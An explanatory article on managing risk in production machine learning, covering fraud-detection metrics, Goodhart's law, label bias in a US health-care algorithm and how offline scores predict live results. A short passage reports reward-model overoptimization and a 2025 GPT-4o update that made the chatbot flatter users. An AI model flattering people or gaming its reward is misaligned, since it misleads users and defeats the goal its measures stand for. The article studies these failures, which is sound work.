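# Managing risk in production machine learning: why optimising a business or statistical metric is not enough

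## What is a production machine learning system, and why is it a source of risk?

In machine learning, a program derives its rules from examples instead of following rules that a programmer wrote by hand. Companies use it to rank search results, recommend products, filter spam, score loan applications and stop fraud. A production machine learning system consists of a model and the data pipelines, software and people that apply its outputs to live cases. Companies usually train, choose and judge these systems by a metric, such as the share of correct predictions or the sales in an experiment. A system can do well on its metric and still cause serious losses to the company that runs it or to other people. These systems therefore need risk management, which means foreseeing those losses, limiting them and preparing for the ones that occur anyway.

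Card fraud detection shows how such a system works. When a customer clicks "purchase", a payment company has to judge whether the customer is authorised to use the card before the payment goes through. Radar, the fraud system of the payment company Stripe, weighs more than 1,000 characteristics of a payment and decides in under 100 milliseconds, according to Stripe's *How we built it*.

### From past payments to live decisions

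An engineer building a fraud model starts with a table of past payments. Each row describes one payment, with columns for the amount, the time, the merchant, the card's limit and perhaps the customer's average spending over the previous month. The last column holds the label, the recorded outcome the model learns to predict, which is 1 for a fraudulent payment and 0 for a genuine one. Labels can be wrong, for example when a cardholder overlooks a small fraudulent charge and the payment is labelled genuine.

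The textbook *Reproducible Machine Learning for Credit Card Fraud Detection* (Le Borgne, Siblini and Lebichot, 2022) defines training as the search for the model parameters that give the lowest error on the labelled rows. A model can do well on those rows merely by fitting patterns that occur in them by chance, so engineers keep some data out of training and measure the error there. *Machine Learning Yearning*, a practical guide by Andrew Ng (2018), divides this held-out data into a development set and a test set. Engineers use the development set to choose between versions of the model, and the test set only to estimate how well the chosen version works. A team that keeps using the test set to make choices will gradually fit the model to it and lose an unbiased estimate. Testing on stored data in this way, before the model affects anyone, is called offline evaluation.

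In live use, the model gives each payment a score between 0 and 1, and a threshold turns the score into a decision. The model is only one part of the typical bank system that Le Borgne and colleagues describe. The terminal first checks the PIN, the balance and the status of the card. Hand-written rules then block certain payments, such as any internet payment to an unsecured website. The model and further hand-written rules score the remaining payments, and investigators look into the alerts, call cardholders and record each payment as genuine or fraudulent. These records go back into the data as new labels, but confirming a fraud can take days or weeks, whereas scoring a payment takes less than a second. Investigators can also check only a few alerts a day and may start ignoring them when too many prove false, so the same model can work well in one bank and badly in another with fewer staff.

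Before fully replacing an old model, a company may run an A/B test, which randomly assigns users to the old or new version and compares the results. Offline evaluation usually relies on a statistical metric, which measures how well predictions match recorded outcomes. A/B tests more often rely on a business metric, which measures commercial results such as sales or retention. The software vendor Ravelin favours two business metrics for explaining fraud models across a business: the block rate (the share of payments the system blocks) and the chargeback rate (the share that banks later reverse after a dispute).

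Both rates are proxies, measurable stand-ins for a goal that is hard to measure. Here the goal is something like stopping thieves without turning honest customers away. The block rate counts declined payments from thieves and honest customers alike, and the chargeback rate leaves honest customers out altogether.

### Counting right and wrong decisions

The table below sorts an invented batch of 100,000 online payments by whether they were fraudulent and whether the model blocked them. As at Stripe, about one payment in 1,000 is fraudulent, and the system wrongly blocks about 0.1% of legitimate payments. The number of frauds caught is made up.

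| | Model flags it | Model lets it through | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraudulent | 60 (true positives) | 40 (false negatives) | 100 |
| Genuine | 100 (false positives) | 99,800 (true negatives) | 99,900 |
| Total | 160 | 99,840 | 100,000 |

Four common statistical metrics come straight from these counts.

| Metric | Definition | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Correct decisions as a share of all payments | (60 + 99,800) ÷ 100,000 = 99.86% |
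| Precision | Frauds as a share of flagged payments | 60 ÷ 160 = 37.5% |
| False positive rate | Flagged payments as a share of genuine ones | 100 ÷ 99,900 ≈ 0.1% |
| False negative rate | Missed frauds as a share of all frauds | 40 ÷ 100 = 40% |

Accuracy is the most familiar of the four and the least useful for this task. A program that flags nothing classifies every genuine payment correctly, misses all 100 frauds and scores 99.9%, higher than the model's score. Le Borgne and colleagues show the same problem with ten payments, two of them fraudulent. A detector that flags nothing is 80% accurate, and so is one that catches both frauds but raises two false alarms. This happens because accuracy gives a missed fraud and a false alarm equal weight, and genuine payments vastly outnumber fraudulent ones. The imbalance is even greater in payments as a whole than at Stripe. The *2025 Report on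 Payment Fraud* (2025), from the European Banking Authority and the European Central Bank, found that roughly 0.015% of card payments by number were fraudulent in 2024, counting all cards issued in the European Economic Area, in shops as well as online.

The same 100 mistakes produce both a low false positive rate and low precision. The model flags only one in a thousand genuine payments, yet five of every eight payments it flags are genuine. Precision can be even lower in practice. For its tools for businesses that issue cards, Stripe gives a precision of 10–15% at the setting that favours fraud prevention, where the tools catch 25–30% of fraud by transaction volume. At the setting that favours approvals, precision rises to 25–30% and the share of fraud caught falls to 10–15%. Which setting is better depends on the costs of missing a fraud and refusing a customer, which the error rates do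 not measure.

A model is calibrated if its scores match observed frequencies. For example, about 20% of the payments scored 0.2 should turn out to be fraudulent.

### Risk as the chance and size of harm

Risk combines the probability of a harm with its size. In their engineering handbook *Machine Learning for High-Risk Applications*, Hall, Curtis and Pandey (2023) multiply the probability of a harm by the likely loss from it to decide how much scrutiny a system needs. They reserve the closest human review for the systems with the highest results.

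An invented example shows how managing risk differs from maximising a score. A retrained fraud model would save €20,000 a year more than the current one, but releasing it carries a 2% chance of a fault in the live data pipeline. The fault would make the system decline every payment for a day, at a cost of €5 million. The expected loss is 0.02 × €5 million, or €100,000, five times the yearly gain. Offline evaluation would measure the gain but not detect the fault, because stored data never pass through the live pipeline. A team that looked only at the score would therefore release the model. To manage the risk, the team could first make sure it can roll back to the earlier version within an hour. If losses build up evenly over the day, this cuts the possible loss to about €208,000 and the expected loss to about €4,200, without changing the model's score.

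The sum also depends on whose losses are counted. The EBA and ECB found that users of payment services, rather than banks and other providers, bore 38% of card fraud losses in 2024. Their share ranged from 12% in some countries to above 87% in others. A bank that tuned its model to its own losses would leave out its customers' share, which depends on the country's liability rules and not on the quality of the predictions. Fraud losses also leave out the harm to customers whose genuine payments fail at the till.

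### How practitioners came to the argument

On 12 September 2018 Ben Lorica, then chief data scientist at the technology publisher O'Reilly, gave a keynote at the Strata Data Conference in New York. In the talk, *Managing risk in machine learning*, Lorica (2018) named fairness, transparency, privacy and security as matters that companies needed to account for as they adopted machine learning. In a Gradient Flow post based on the talk, he wrote that optimising statistical or business metrics alone "will not suffice" because models are going into so many real-world settings. Lenders and hospitals may need to be able to explain a model's output. In self-driving cars and medicine, safety and estimates of error come first. He also listed privacy, security, fairness and reliability as concerns.

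Lorica's list is useful because models with the same counts of right and wrong decisions can still differ on its items. For example, two fraud models may have identical error rates even though only one exposes its customers' purchase histories. A month before the keynote, BigDATAwire (2018) reported on an O'Reilly survey in which 43% of respondents already had privacy on their checklist and 40% had fairness and bias. Those figures measure awareness and are weak evidence that anyone would hold back a model over these concerns.

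Most of the post concerns privacy and fairness. For privacy, Lorica cited existing tools, such as methods that protect individuals' data by adding random noise during model building. For fairness, he held that no standard procedure can show that a model is fair, and that data scientists and domain experts have to judge it together. He also cited a proposal, from a 2018 report by the Future of Privacy Forum and the software company Immuta, that data scientists independent of a model's builders should validate it. He called reliability and safety extremely important but did not discuss them further, and he did not explain how to weigh these concerns against each other or against accuracy.

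Engineers at Google had already written at length about reliability in terms of technical debt, Ward Cunningham's 1992 metaphor for the way moving quickly in software engineering creates extra work later. *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems* (Sculley, Holt and colleagues, 2015) argues that machine learning systems accumulate this debt unusually fast, and that most of it lies outside the model. A mature system that relies on general-purpose packages may be at most 5% machine learning code and at least 95% "glue code", which moves data in and out of those packages.

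The risk comes from the connections between the system's parts. Sculley and colleagues call this "Changing Anything Changes Everything". If the values of one input shift, the weight the model places on every other input may shift too. Similarly, if staff set the fraud threshold by hand at 0.5 and a retrained model then gives slightly higher scores overall, the system will block more customers, although nobody decided that it should. The paper also describes undeclared consumers, which are other systems that use a model's output without its builders' knowledge. If another department had begun to set credit limits from the logged fraud scores, an improvement to the fraud model could suddenly change people's credit limits.

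This framing explains how a system can fail even when its model performs as well as before on every offline test. The paper's evidence is mostly the experience of engineers at one company, with few measurements. Its most dramatic example, the trading firm Knight Capital's loss of $465 million in 45 minutes, apparently because of obsolete experimental code, involved ordinary trading software. The paper concedes that technical debt provides no strict metric that a team could track over time. It also says almost nothing about the people these systems affect. The problems it describes are maintenance, delay and malfunction, so a system that ran reliably and cheaply but treated some customers unjustly would have no technical debt by its definition.

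Hall, Curtis and Pandey (2023) start from harm instead, loosely defining an AI incident as any outcome of a system that could cause harm. They sort incidents into failures of the system, attacks on it, and abuses of it by people with bad intentions. An attack can ruin even a carefully tested system. Microsoft's Tay, a chatbot that learned from its conversations on Twitter, had prepared answers for some sensitive topics, but users fed it racist and sexual messages, and the company shut it down sixteen hours after release. Hall and colleagues then consider who in the organisation answers for a failure, who may question the builders, and who can take the system offline. They adapt much of this from US bank supervisors' guidance on model risk.

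The main example is the property company Zillow, which began buying and reselling houses in 2018. At first, local estate agents priced each house, staff combined that price with the company's algorithmic estimate, and a team of experts vetted the offer. Zillow later phased these experts out to make offers faster. When the algorithm lagged behind a fast-rising market in early 2021, the company reportedly made its offers more attractive, and it was soon buying almost 10,000 houses a quarter. In November 2021 it wrote down its stock of houses by more than $500 million, closed the house-buying business and announced about 2,000 redundancies, a quarter of its workforce.

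The Zillow case supports the claim that the harm from a prediction depends on the system around it. Zillow's estimates had once only drawn visitors to a website, but now they committed the company to purchases, and fewer people checked them before it spent the money. The case is weaker evidence that better governance would have saved the venture, because Hall and colleagues rely on press reports, say that they do not know what controls Zillow had, and acknowledge that the pandemic, labour shortages and supply problems played a part. They place the field at its "very dawn" and offer a wide choice of controls, none of which they consider "a silver bullet". Their evidence for these controls is also limited, because they support each one with precedent from banking and computer security and do not compare firms that adopted it with firms that did not.

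### The case for a better metric

Someone who trusts metrics can accept all of these failures and conclude that the company chose the wrong metric and should choose a better one. Ng's guide gives a practical reason for using a single metric. A team improving a model tries dozens of ideas, and much of its progress comes from gains of around 0.1%, which are too small to notice by using the product. One agreed metric lets the team rank every version immediately and move on, instead of relying on impressions that are slow to form.

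According to Ng, a team that cares about several metrics can average them, or set limits on all but one and optimise the remaining one. For a voice assistant that wakes when it hears its name, he suggests minimising how often it fails to wake when called, while allowing no more than one false awakening every 24 hours. A fraud team could similarly minimise missed frauds, while requiring the system to block no more than 0.1% of genuine payments and answer within 100 milliseconds.

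Ng also advises teams to change a metric that turns out to be wrong, rather than go on picking models by hand. In his example, a team builds an app that finds pictures of cats, and the more accurate of two models occasionally lets pornography through. The less accurate model is plainly the better product, so the team should change the metric, for instance by penalising pornographic images heavily. The lecture *When to change dev test sets and metrics* teaches the same rule, that a metric should be replaced when it ranks two models in the wrong order.

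Fraud detection has developed in much this way. When accuracy proved misleading, researchers turned to the area under the ROC curve, a single number that summarises performance at every threshold. When that too proved misleading for rare events, recent work recommended average precision, which draws on precision and recall, the share of frauds caught. Le Borgne and colleagues recount this history, which can support either side of the argument. Each failure led to a better measure, but the area under the curve was still the de facto standard when they wrote, even though research against it had already appeared. In Ng's example, too, the team learns of the offending images by trying out the models, so the correction depends on somebody first looking beyond the metric, and relying on that does little harm in a cat app.

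The most ambitious version of the reply absorbs risk into the metric. Le Borgne and colleagues give the formula for a weighted loss, which charges each kind of error at its own price:

weighted loss = (missed frauds × cost of each + false alarms × cost of each) ÷ number of payments

If a missed fraud costs €100 and a false alarm €5, the errors of the model in the table above cost 40 × €100 + 100 × €5 = €4,500, or 4.5 cents a payment. Flagging nothing costs 100 × €100 = €10,000, or 10 cents a payment. The model is therefore better than flagging nothing when measured by cost, even though its accuracy is lower. The same sum could in principle include other harms, such as a pipeline fault or a data leak, each counted as its probability times its cost.

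The model's value then depends on these prices. If a wrongly refused customer costs €60 instead of €5, because some never come back, the model is no better than having none. Le Borgne and colleagues report that such costs are difficult to set in practice and that the field has no agreed way of measuring them. A defender of metrics can still argue that a company that switches the model on is already acting as if a refused customer costs less than €60, and that writing the figure down lets other people dispute it.

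## Why can a metric improve while the goal behind it suffers?

Choosing a better metric may not be enough, because the metric may stop tracking the goal once people and software start pushing it up. Goodhart's law describes this risk. In a 1975 article on British monetary policy, the economist Charles Goodhart wrote that any pattern found in statistics "will tend to collapse" once people use it to control something. The more familiar wording, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", comes from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern, who was writing about university audits in 1997. According to *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025), she was popularising a reformulation by Keith Hoskin, and researchers have tried to formalise the law mathematically only in recent years.

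Neither wording explains what causes the outcome it describes. Two causes matter here, and they call for different remedies. First, when a company picks the highest scorer among many options, it tends to pick one whose score is inflated by chance. Second, when a company makes a score its target, people put effort into whatever raises the score, including things that harm the goal.

### How selection favours errors

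Suppose an online publisher is choosing among many versions of a recommendation model. Let U, the goal, be how much a version really helps readers, and let M be its measured score. Suppose M = U + E, where the error E is independent of U, and both U and E are normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1.

One version scores M = 3. Because U and E have the same distribution, neither is likelier than the other to have produced the high score, and on average each contributed half of it. The expected value of U is therefore 1.5. For other variances the formula is:

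expected U = M × variance of U ÷ (variance of U + variance of E)

If the error had a variance of only 0.25, a score of 3 would imply an expected U of 2.4.

The score of a version picked at random has an expected error of zero, but the team picks the winner for its high score, so the expected error in the winning score grows as the team tries more versions.

| Versions tried | Expected score of the winner | Expected U of the winner | Gap |
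|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.18 | 1.09 | 1.09 |
| 100 | 3.55 | 1.77 | 1.77 |
| 1,000 | 4.58 | 2.29 | 2.29 |
| 10,000 | 5.45 | 2.72 | 2.72 |

The team should still prefer the top-scoring version, because expected performance on the goal rises with the score. The danger is taking the score at face value. If switching to a new version has drawbacks equivalent to 2 points, a team that tries 100 versions and trusts the top score will expect a net gain of 1.55 but lose 0.23 on average.

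*Embedded Agency* (2019) describes this as the easiest form of Goodhart's law to overcome, since anyone who knows the usual size of the errors can discount the score accordingly. A team can also measure the winner again on new data, such as Ng's separate test set, which will contain a new error.

Discounting is much harder when errors are heavy-tailed, which means that extreme values are rare but far more common than under a bell curve. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves two results about picking only options that score above some bar. If the error is independent of the goal and its tail is light enough, and the goal has no upper limit, then raising the bar raises the expected value of the goal without limit. If the error's tail is sufficiently heavier than the goal's, raising the bar eventually brings the expected value of the goal back to what choosing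 at random would give, because an extremely high score then almost always comes from an extremely large error.

A rare fault can have a similar effect. Suppose a logging bug adds 10 points to the score of one version in 1,000. A search over 100 versions probably won't include a faulty one, and the winner's expected U is about 1.6. A search over 1,000 versions includes one faulty version on average, and any faulty version present nearly always wins. The winner's expected U falls to about 1.0, so searching ten times as many versions leaves readers worse off.

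El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, call Goodhart's law weak when pushing the metric further no longer helps the goal, and strong when it does harm. They also calculate how selective a company can safely be when the metric and the goal have a correlation of 0.99 across all options. If the errors are thick-tailed, choosing a smaller group than the top 14% can be counterproductive, and choosing the top 1% safely would take a correlation of 0.99995. With normally distributed errors, by their rough formula, a correlation of 0.99 would keep the metric informative down to about one option in 50 billion. A high correlation across ordinary cases therefore doesn't make a metric safe to optimise unless the company also knows something about its rare, large errors.

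Some evidence suggests that light tails occur in practice. Kwa and colleagues examined two reward models, which learn from human ratings to score the answers of language models. Across 16,000 generated answers, the larger model's scores looked roughly normally distributed, which Kwa and colleagues take as a sign that the errors are light-tailed too. But they expect these errors to depend on the quality of the answer, while their reassuring proof assumes that they don't. They also warn that other sources of reward may have heavier tails.

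### How a target diverts effort

A metric can also mislead when it contains no random error. Suppose the publisher has one unit of effort to split between quality, q, and clickbait, c. The metric is clicks, M = q + 2c, and the goal is the benefit to readers, U = q − c. Since q = 1 − c, these become M = 1 + c and U = 1 − 2c, so moving effort from quality to clickbait raises clicks and lowers the benefit to readers. Maximising clicks gives c = 1, with M = 2 and U = −1, whereas putting all the effort into quality gives M = 1 and U = 1.

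An analyst could easily miss this in past data. Suppose that before clicks became a target, every editorial team put 80% of its effort into quality and 20% into clickbait, and the teams differed only in their total effort, e. Each team would then have had M = 1.2e and U = 0.6e. The analyst would have found a perfect correlation between clicks and benefit and recommended clicks as the ideal proxy. The correlation held only because the mix was fixed, and the new target gave every team a reason to change the mix. Retesting the winner on fresh data exposes a lucky score, but it does not help here because the clicks are real and will appear again.

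Software can improve a metric without serving the goal behind it, even when nobody intends this. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives the example of a reward model that has learned to favour long answers, because informative answers tend to be both long and good. Selecting answers by that model's score yields longer answers that are no better. In a well-known case, OpenAI's 2025 update to GPT-4o made the chatbot flatter its users, as the product drifted towards what people rate highly.

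*The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) summarises David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant's four variants of Goodhart's law. The "regressional" variant is the selection of errors described above. In the "causal" variant, the metric and the goal are correlated but neither causes the other, as with long answers, so raising the metric may do nothing for the goal. In the "adversarial" variant, people game the metric, as when thieves learn which payments a fraud model lets through. In the "extremal" variant, a relationship that holds in the ordinary range changes at the extremes, where nobody has data. These variants can occur together, and the publisher's clickbait could come from a causal mistake by the software or from writers deliberately gaming the metric.

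### A health-care algorithm that predicted the wrong thing

A metric can also fail when its error differs systematically between groups of people, even if nobody has changed their behaviour to meet a target. The best-documented case comes from American health care. Health systems run "high-risk care management" programmes, which give patients with complex needs extra help, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments. Places are expensive, so health systems rely on commercial algorithms to choose the patients. By industry estimates, such tools score about 200 million people in the United States each year.

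*Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) studied the risk scores that one widely used tool gave primary care patients at a large academic hospital from 2013 to 2015. The main sample had 6,079 Black patients and 43,539 White patients. The hospital automatically identified patients at or above the 97th percentile of risk for the programme. It referred those above the 55th percentile to their doctors, who considered whether to enrol them.

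The goal was to find patients with great health needs, but insurance data do not record need, so the developers trained the algorithm to predict each patient's total medical costs over the coming year. It used the previous year's insurance claims, including diagnoses, medications and costs, and did not use race.

The algorithm predicted cost, its training label, well for both groups. At the median risk score, patients' later costs averaged $5,147 for Black patients and $4,995 for White patients. In the top 5% of scores, they averaged $35,541 and $34,059. An auditor checking calibration on cost would have found almost nothing wrong and, if anything, a slight underestimate of Black patients' costs.

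Obermeyer and colleagues then linked the scores to medical records. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had 26.3% more chronic illnesses than White patients with the same score (4.8 against 3.8). At any given score, they also had more severe high blood pressure, diabetes, kidney failure and anaemia. This happened because the algorithm was trained to predict spending, and the health system spent $1,801 a year less on Black patients than on White patients with the same number of chronic illnesses. Likely explanations, according to the paper, include difficulty getting to appointments, less trust in doctors and discrimination. In terms of M = U + E, the error was lower on average for Black patients, so choosing the highest scorers passed over many who were sicker. More data would only have made the algorithm better at predicting the gap in spending.

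To estimate how much this disadvantaged Black patients, Obermeyer and colleagues ran a simulation. They took a White patient just above the cut-off and a Black patient just below it, and swapped the two if the Black patient had more chronic illnesses. They repeated this until the patients at the margin were equally ill. With the cut-off at the 97th percentile, the swaps raised the Black share of selected patients from 17.7% to 46.5%. The 46.5% figure measures the disparity and does not forecast what a repaired algorithm would achieve, because the simulation compares patients by their actual illnesses, which a model has to predict.

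As a more practical test, Obermeyer and colleagues changed the label. They trained three new models in the same way, without race as an input, on two-thirds of the data and tested them on the rest. One predicted total costs, another the avoidable costs of emergency visits and hospital stays, and the third the number of chronic conditions that would flare up. The table shows what each model's top 3% of patients accounted for.

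| Label | Share of all costs | Share of avoidable costs | Share of active chronic conditions | Black share of the group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable costs | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Chronic conditions | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

The three models differ by at most 4.4 percentage points on the first three measures, so a team comparing their predictive performance could reasonably have chosen any of them. But the share of Black patients is nearly twice as high with one model as with another.

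The doctors who made the final decisions corrected little of this. Of the patients who entered the programme, 19.2% were Black. Randomly choosing the same numbers of patients from the same risk bands would have given 18.3%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Choosing the patients with the worst predicted health from each band would have given 26.9%. Administrative rules also affected enrolment, so the comparison does not isolate the doctors' judgement. Still, it is a warning for any company that expects human review to catch a bad label, since the reviewers here worked from a list that already reflected the label.

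Obermeyer and colleagues then contacted the manufacturer, which repeated the analysis on 3,695,943 insured patients and confirmed the result. At equal risk scores, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients. The researchers and the manufacturer kept the inputs and training process the same but replaced the cost label with an index that combined predicted cost and predicted health, which reduced the excess by 84%, to 7,758.

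A better label removed most of the problem, so someone who trusts metrics can fairly call this a success. But the industry had shown no sign of finding the problem through its own measures. When the Society of Actuaries compared the ten most widely used algorithms in 2016, including this one, it judged them by how accurately they predicted cost. The correction came from outsiders who had access to medical records and a different idea of what the score was for.

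### What later work has found about labels

The problem turned out to be common. *Algorithmic Bias Playbook* (Obermeyer, Nissan and colleagues, 2021) draws on work with dozens of health-care providers, insurers, technology companies and regulators. It reports that algorithms built to predict the wrong thing were far more common than algorithms that predicted the right thing but did so poorly for some group. For example, algorithms that predict missed appointments are meant to find patients who choose not to come, but the data also include those who had no way of getting there. Emergency departments rank patients partly by the resources they will probably use, which vary with race and insurance even among equally urgent cases. The playbook doesn't give the number of algorithms examined or the number that failed, so we can't calculate a rate from it.

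Adding an input can also make a model worse at predicting the outcome of interest when its label is only a proxy for that outcome, as Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2024) proved in *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink*. Engineers usually assume that an extra input will at worst do nothing. The paper's example is two people with the same number of past arrests, one of whom lives in a heavily policed neighbourhood. If neighbourhood has little effect on behaviour, that person has probably committed fewer offences, because each offence there is more likely to lead to an arrest. A model trained to predict arrests will still rate that person as the higher risk if it knows the neighbourhood, because they are more likely to be arrested again. Including the neighbourhood therefore improves the model's predictions of arrests but makes its predictions of crime less accurate.

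They found the same pattern in a synthetic version of the hospital data that Obermeyer and colleagues had released. Both models predicted cost, but one used 150 inputs and the other used 128, leaving out past spending and demographic details. A team that tested only on cost would have preferred the one with 150 inputs. Yet at every programme size, the smaller model found more of the patients who went on to have at least three chronic diseases, and it enrolled more Black patients.

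Replacing cost with diagnoses does not solve the problem, because a diagnosis is also a proxy. *The Label Is Not the Disease* (Jeong, Anand and colleagues, 2026) used data from UK Biobank, a research project that tested every participant's blood at enrolment, whether or not a doctor had requested it. Among 186,449 participants, 19% of those with blood values in the diabetes range had no diagnosis or treatment on record, as did 32% of those in the chronic kidney disease range and 62% of those in the anaemia range.

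Jeong and colleagues then trained models to choose which people without a diagnosis should have a blood test. When each model could select 10% of these people, the models trained on recorded diagnoses found 23% to 29% fewer cases than those trained on blood values, depending on the disease. For anaemia, finding one case took 15 tests with the model trained on diagnoses, 11 with the model trained on blood values and 33 with random testing.

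The label also distorted the evaluation. A hospital would normally test such a model by comparing its predictions with later diagnoses. Among the anaemia models that Jeong and colleagues compared, the one that best predicted later diagnoses was the worst at detecting anaemia-range blood values at enrolment. It had learned who gets diagnosed, which is what the usual test measures.

In this study, doctors had recorded anaemia more often in non-white participants and in those from the most deprived areas, even after allowing for severity. The American case might suggest the opposite bias, so a company cannot guess from one case whom a label will disadvantage in another. A single blood value is also an imperfect measure of disease. When the project remeasured people who had been in the anaemia range and still had no diagnosis, only 26% were still in that range.

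A care programme exists to help people, so even a perfect measure of illness might be the wrong label for choosing its patients. Obermeyer and colleagues noted that health systems assume the patients with the greatest needs will benefit most. *Comparing Alternative Approaches to Care Management Prioritization* (2026) tested an alternative in Washington State with 9,266 adults on Medicaid, the public insurance programme for people on low incomes. One group of clinics kept ranking patients by their predicted risk of needing acute care, while another switched to ranking them by how much the programme was likely to reduce that risk. The clinics that switched had 92.4 fewer emergency visits and hospital stays per 1,000 patient-months than those that did not.

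Ranking by risk tended to favour patients with several established conditions who were already often in hospital. According to *Comparing Alternative Approaches to Care Management Prioritization*, ranking by benefit instead favoured people at a turning point, such as those with a new diagnosis or a refused insurance claim. The study is some of the most direct evidence that changing the label in a live system changes results. However, it compared two groups of clinics without randomly assigning patients, so other differences between the clinics could explain part of the effect.

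Benefit is also much harder to predict than risk. No patient can both receive the help and go without it, so past data never show how much the help changed a patient's outcome, which is what the model has to learn. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) makes this point, and adds that there can be strong moral reasons to help those at greatest risk first, even when others would gain more. Choosing a label then means deciding who deserves help, and measuring accuracy cannot settle that decision.

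### When a proxy is safe enough to use

A proxy can differ from its goal and still lead to the best result. In the publisher's example, suppose that clicks equal q + wc, where w is the number of clicks that a unit of clickbait earns. If w is below 1, a publisher that maximises clicks will put all its effort into quality. This is true even at w = 0.5, where clickbait still raises the metric while harming readers. If w is above 1, all the effort goes into clickbait. A small change in readers' habits, from w = 0.9 to w = 1.1, would therefore take the goal from its best value to its worst. A company needs to know whether the metric ranks its options in the right order, including options that nobody has tried yet, and a correlation in past data is weak evidence that it does.

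The risk also depends on how hard the company optimises the metric. A proxy that is good enough to remove the worst third of a list may be useless for finding the best item in a million, especially if a few scores contain very large errors. Optimising harder is less risky when the people being measured cannot easily change their behaviour to suit the metric, and when the company can check the top-scoring item with an independent measurement.

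Systematic errors are harder to find, because a model can predict a bad label very well for every group. Obermeyer, Nissan and colleagues recommend a test in which the team writes down what an ideal algorithm would predict, sorts people by the actual algorithm's score, and checks whether people in different groups with the same score have the same level of need. Unlike most fairness definitions in use, this test compares the score with the goal and not only with the label. It therefore requires some measure of the goal, but Zanger-Tishler and colleagues suggest collecting the true outcome for a small subset of people when collecting it for everyone would cost too much.

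A small sample can be enough to compare labels. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* describes AEquity, a method that needed only 1,024 patients, 3% of the available data, to compare total costs, avoidable costs and chronic conditions as labels in the hospital case. People still have to propose the labels to compare, and a sensible label doesn't guarantee a fair model. The US Department of Veterans Affairs uses models that predict hospitalisation and death, which reflect health more closely than cost does. These models are accurate for veterans in general, but *Eliminating Algorithmic Racial Bias in Clinical Decision Support Algorithms* mentions an unpublished analysis that may show that they miss Black veterans at high risk of dying within a year.

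A proxy that is safe for one task can be unsafe for a very similar one. In the UK Biobank data, 81% of people with undiagnosed diabetes-range values had a diagnosis or treatment on record within five years. Jeong and colleagues therefore consider later diagnoses a reasonable proxy for the blood test when judging a diabetes model. For anaemia the figure was 31%, and using later diagnoses to compare models favoured the wrong one.

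## Do test scores and short experiments predict the results a company wants?

A company can find out how far to trust a metric by comparing it with what happened after earlier releases. Companies that can experiment on their users typically use offline evaluation to narrow many versions of a model down to a few, then compare those few in an A/B test that often lasts two weeks or less. For this to work, the offline score has to predict the result of the A/B test, and that result has to predict whether the company gets what it wants over months or years, such as customers who stay.

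### From offline score to live result

The travel site Booking.com checked whether better offline scores had brought better business results. In a 2019 paper on about 150 models, its data scientists Lucas Bernardi, Themis Mavridis and Pablo Estevez compared pairs of models, one already in use and one newer. Every existing model had proved its value in an earlier randomised trial, according to the extracts in Motohashi (2019), *論文解説 150 Successful Machine Learning Models*. For each pair, they plotted the newer model's relative gains on an offline metric and on a business metric measured in a new trial. The business metrics included conversion, the share of visitors who book. The offline metric was the area under the ROC curve for models that sort cases into classes, and mean reciprocal rank for models that rank items. Mean reciprocal rank gives a model one point for putting the right item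 first, half a point for second place, a third for third place and so on, then averages the points.

Data Science Central's *Surprise* reports that the plot covered 23 classifiers and rankers, and that the correlation between the two gains was −0.1. With so few comparisons, the standard formula gives a 90% confidence interval of about −0.44 to 0.26. The data therefore count against a strong positive relationship but don't rule out a weak one.

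*150 successful machine learning models* summarises four explanations that Bernardi and his colleagues suggested. One is saturation, which means that after years of improvements to a product, a better model may have little business value left to add.

A new model's effect can also be hard to detect because most users would often see the same thing under either version. Motohashi describes a model that is right 80% of the time and a successor that corrects half of the first model's errors but makes new ones in 5% of cases. The successor is right 85% of the time, but the two models disagree in only 15% of cases. Booking.com restricts such trials to the users for whom the models disagree. Even then, with 15% disagreement, it needs nearly seven times as many visitors to detect an effect of a given size on those users as it would if the models disagreed for everyone.

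The third explanation is that the model raises a proxy, such as clicks, too well. One Booking.com model learned to recommend hotels very similar to the one a user was viewing. Users clicked on them, presumably to compare them, but so many near-identical choices overwhelmed them and hurt conversion. Finally, very accurate predictions can unsettle people, who may not like a website guessing their plans.

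Speed may also affect results, and offline scores usually ignore it. When Booking.com deliberately slowed its site by about 30%, it lost about 0.5% of conversions. A larger model that scores better offline but takes longer to answer could therefore lose the company money.

The comparison could miss a real relationship because it combines different products and metrics, and because random error in the trials pushes any correlation towards zero. It also provides little evidence about whether offline scores can weed out bad models, since each newer model competed with a proven one. Bernardi and his colleagues kept using offline scores for roughly that purpose, and called offline performance "just a health check".

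The evidence from Amazon's product search is much more favourable. In *How Well do Offline Metrics Predict Online Performance of Product Ranking Models?*, Wang, Gao and colleagues (2023) compared 114 pairs of ranking models. They tested each pair live by interleaving, which shows each shopper a single list merging both models' results. The winner was the model that did better on units purchased. Interleaving needs far less traffic than an A/B test, so they could compare this many pairs. They also replayed about two million real queries and scored the models' results on 36 offline metrics.

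On the best offline metrics, the live winner had the higher score in 107 of the 114 pairs, or 93.9%. Among the 101 pairs with a statistically significant live difference, the winner scored higher offline in 98, or 97%. The same was true in nine of the other 13 pairs, although the live winner is uncertain in those 13.

These results depended heavily on the label. The best metrics used whether shoppers bought a product, or how many units they bought. Other metrics used an estimated purchase probability, which divides a product's purchases by the number of times shoppers saw it and corrects for its position on the page. With that label, the offline score matched the live result in only 62% to 78% of pairs, depending on the version of the metric, against about 50% for a coin toss. Yet the metrics based on purchase probability separated the models slightly more sharply than the others. On some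 of them, more than 99% of all possible pairs of models had significantly different scores. A team could therefore get a statistically significant result from its offline data and still choose the worse model about a quarter of the time.

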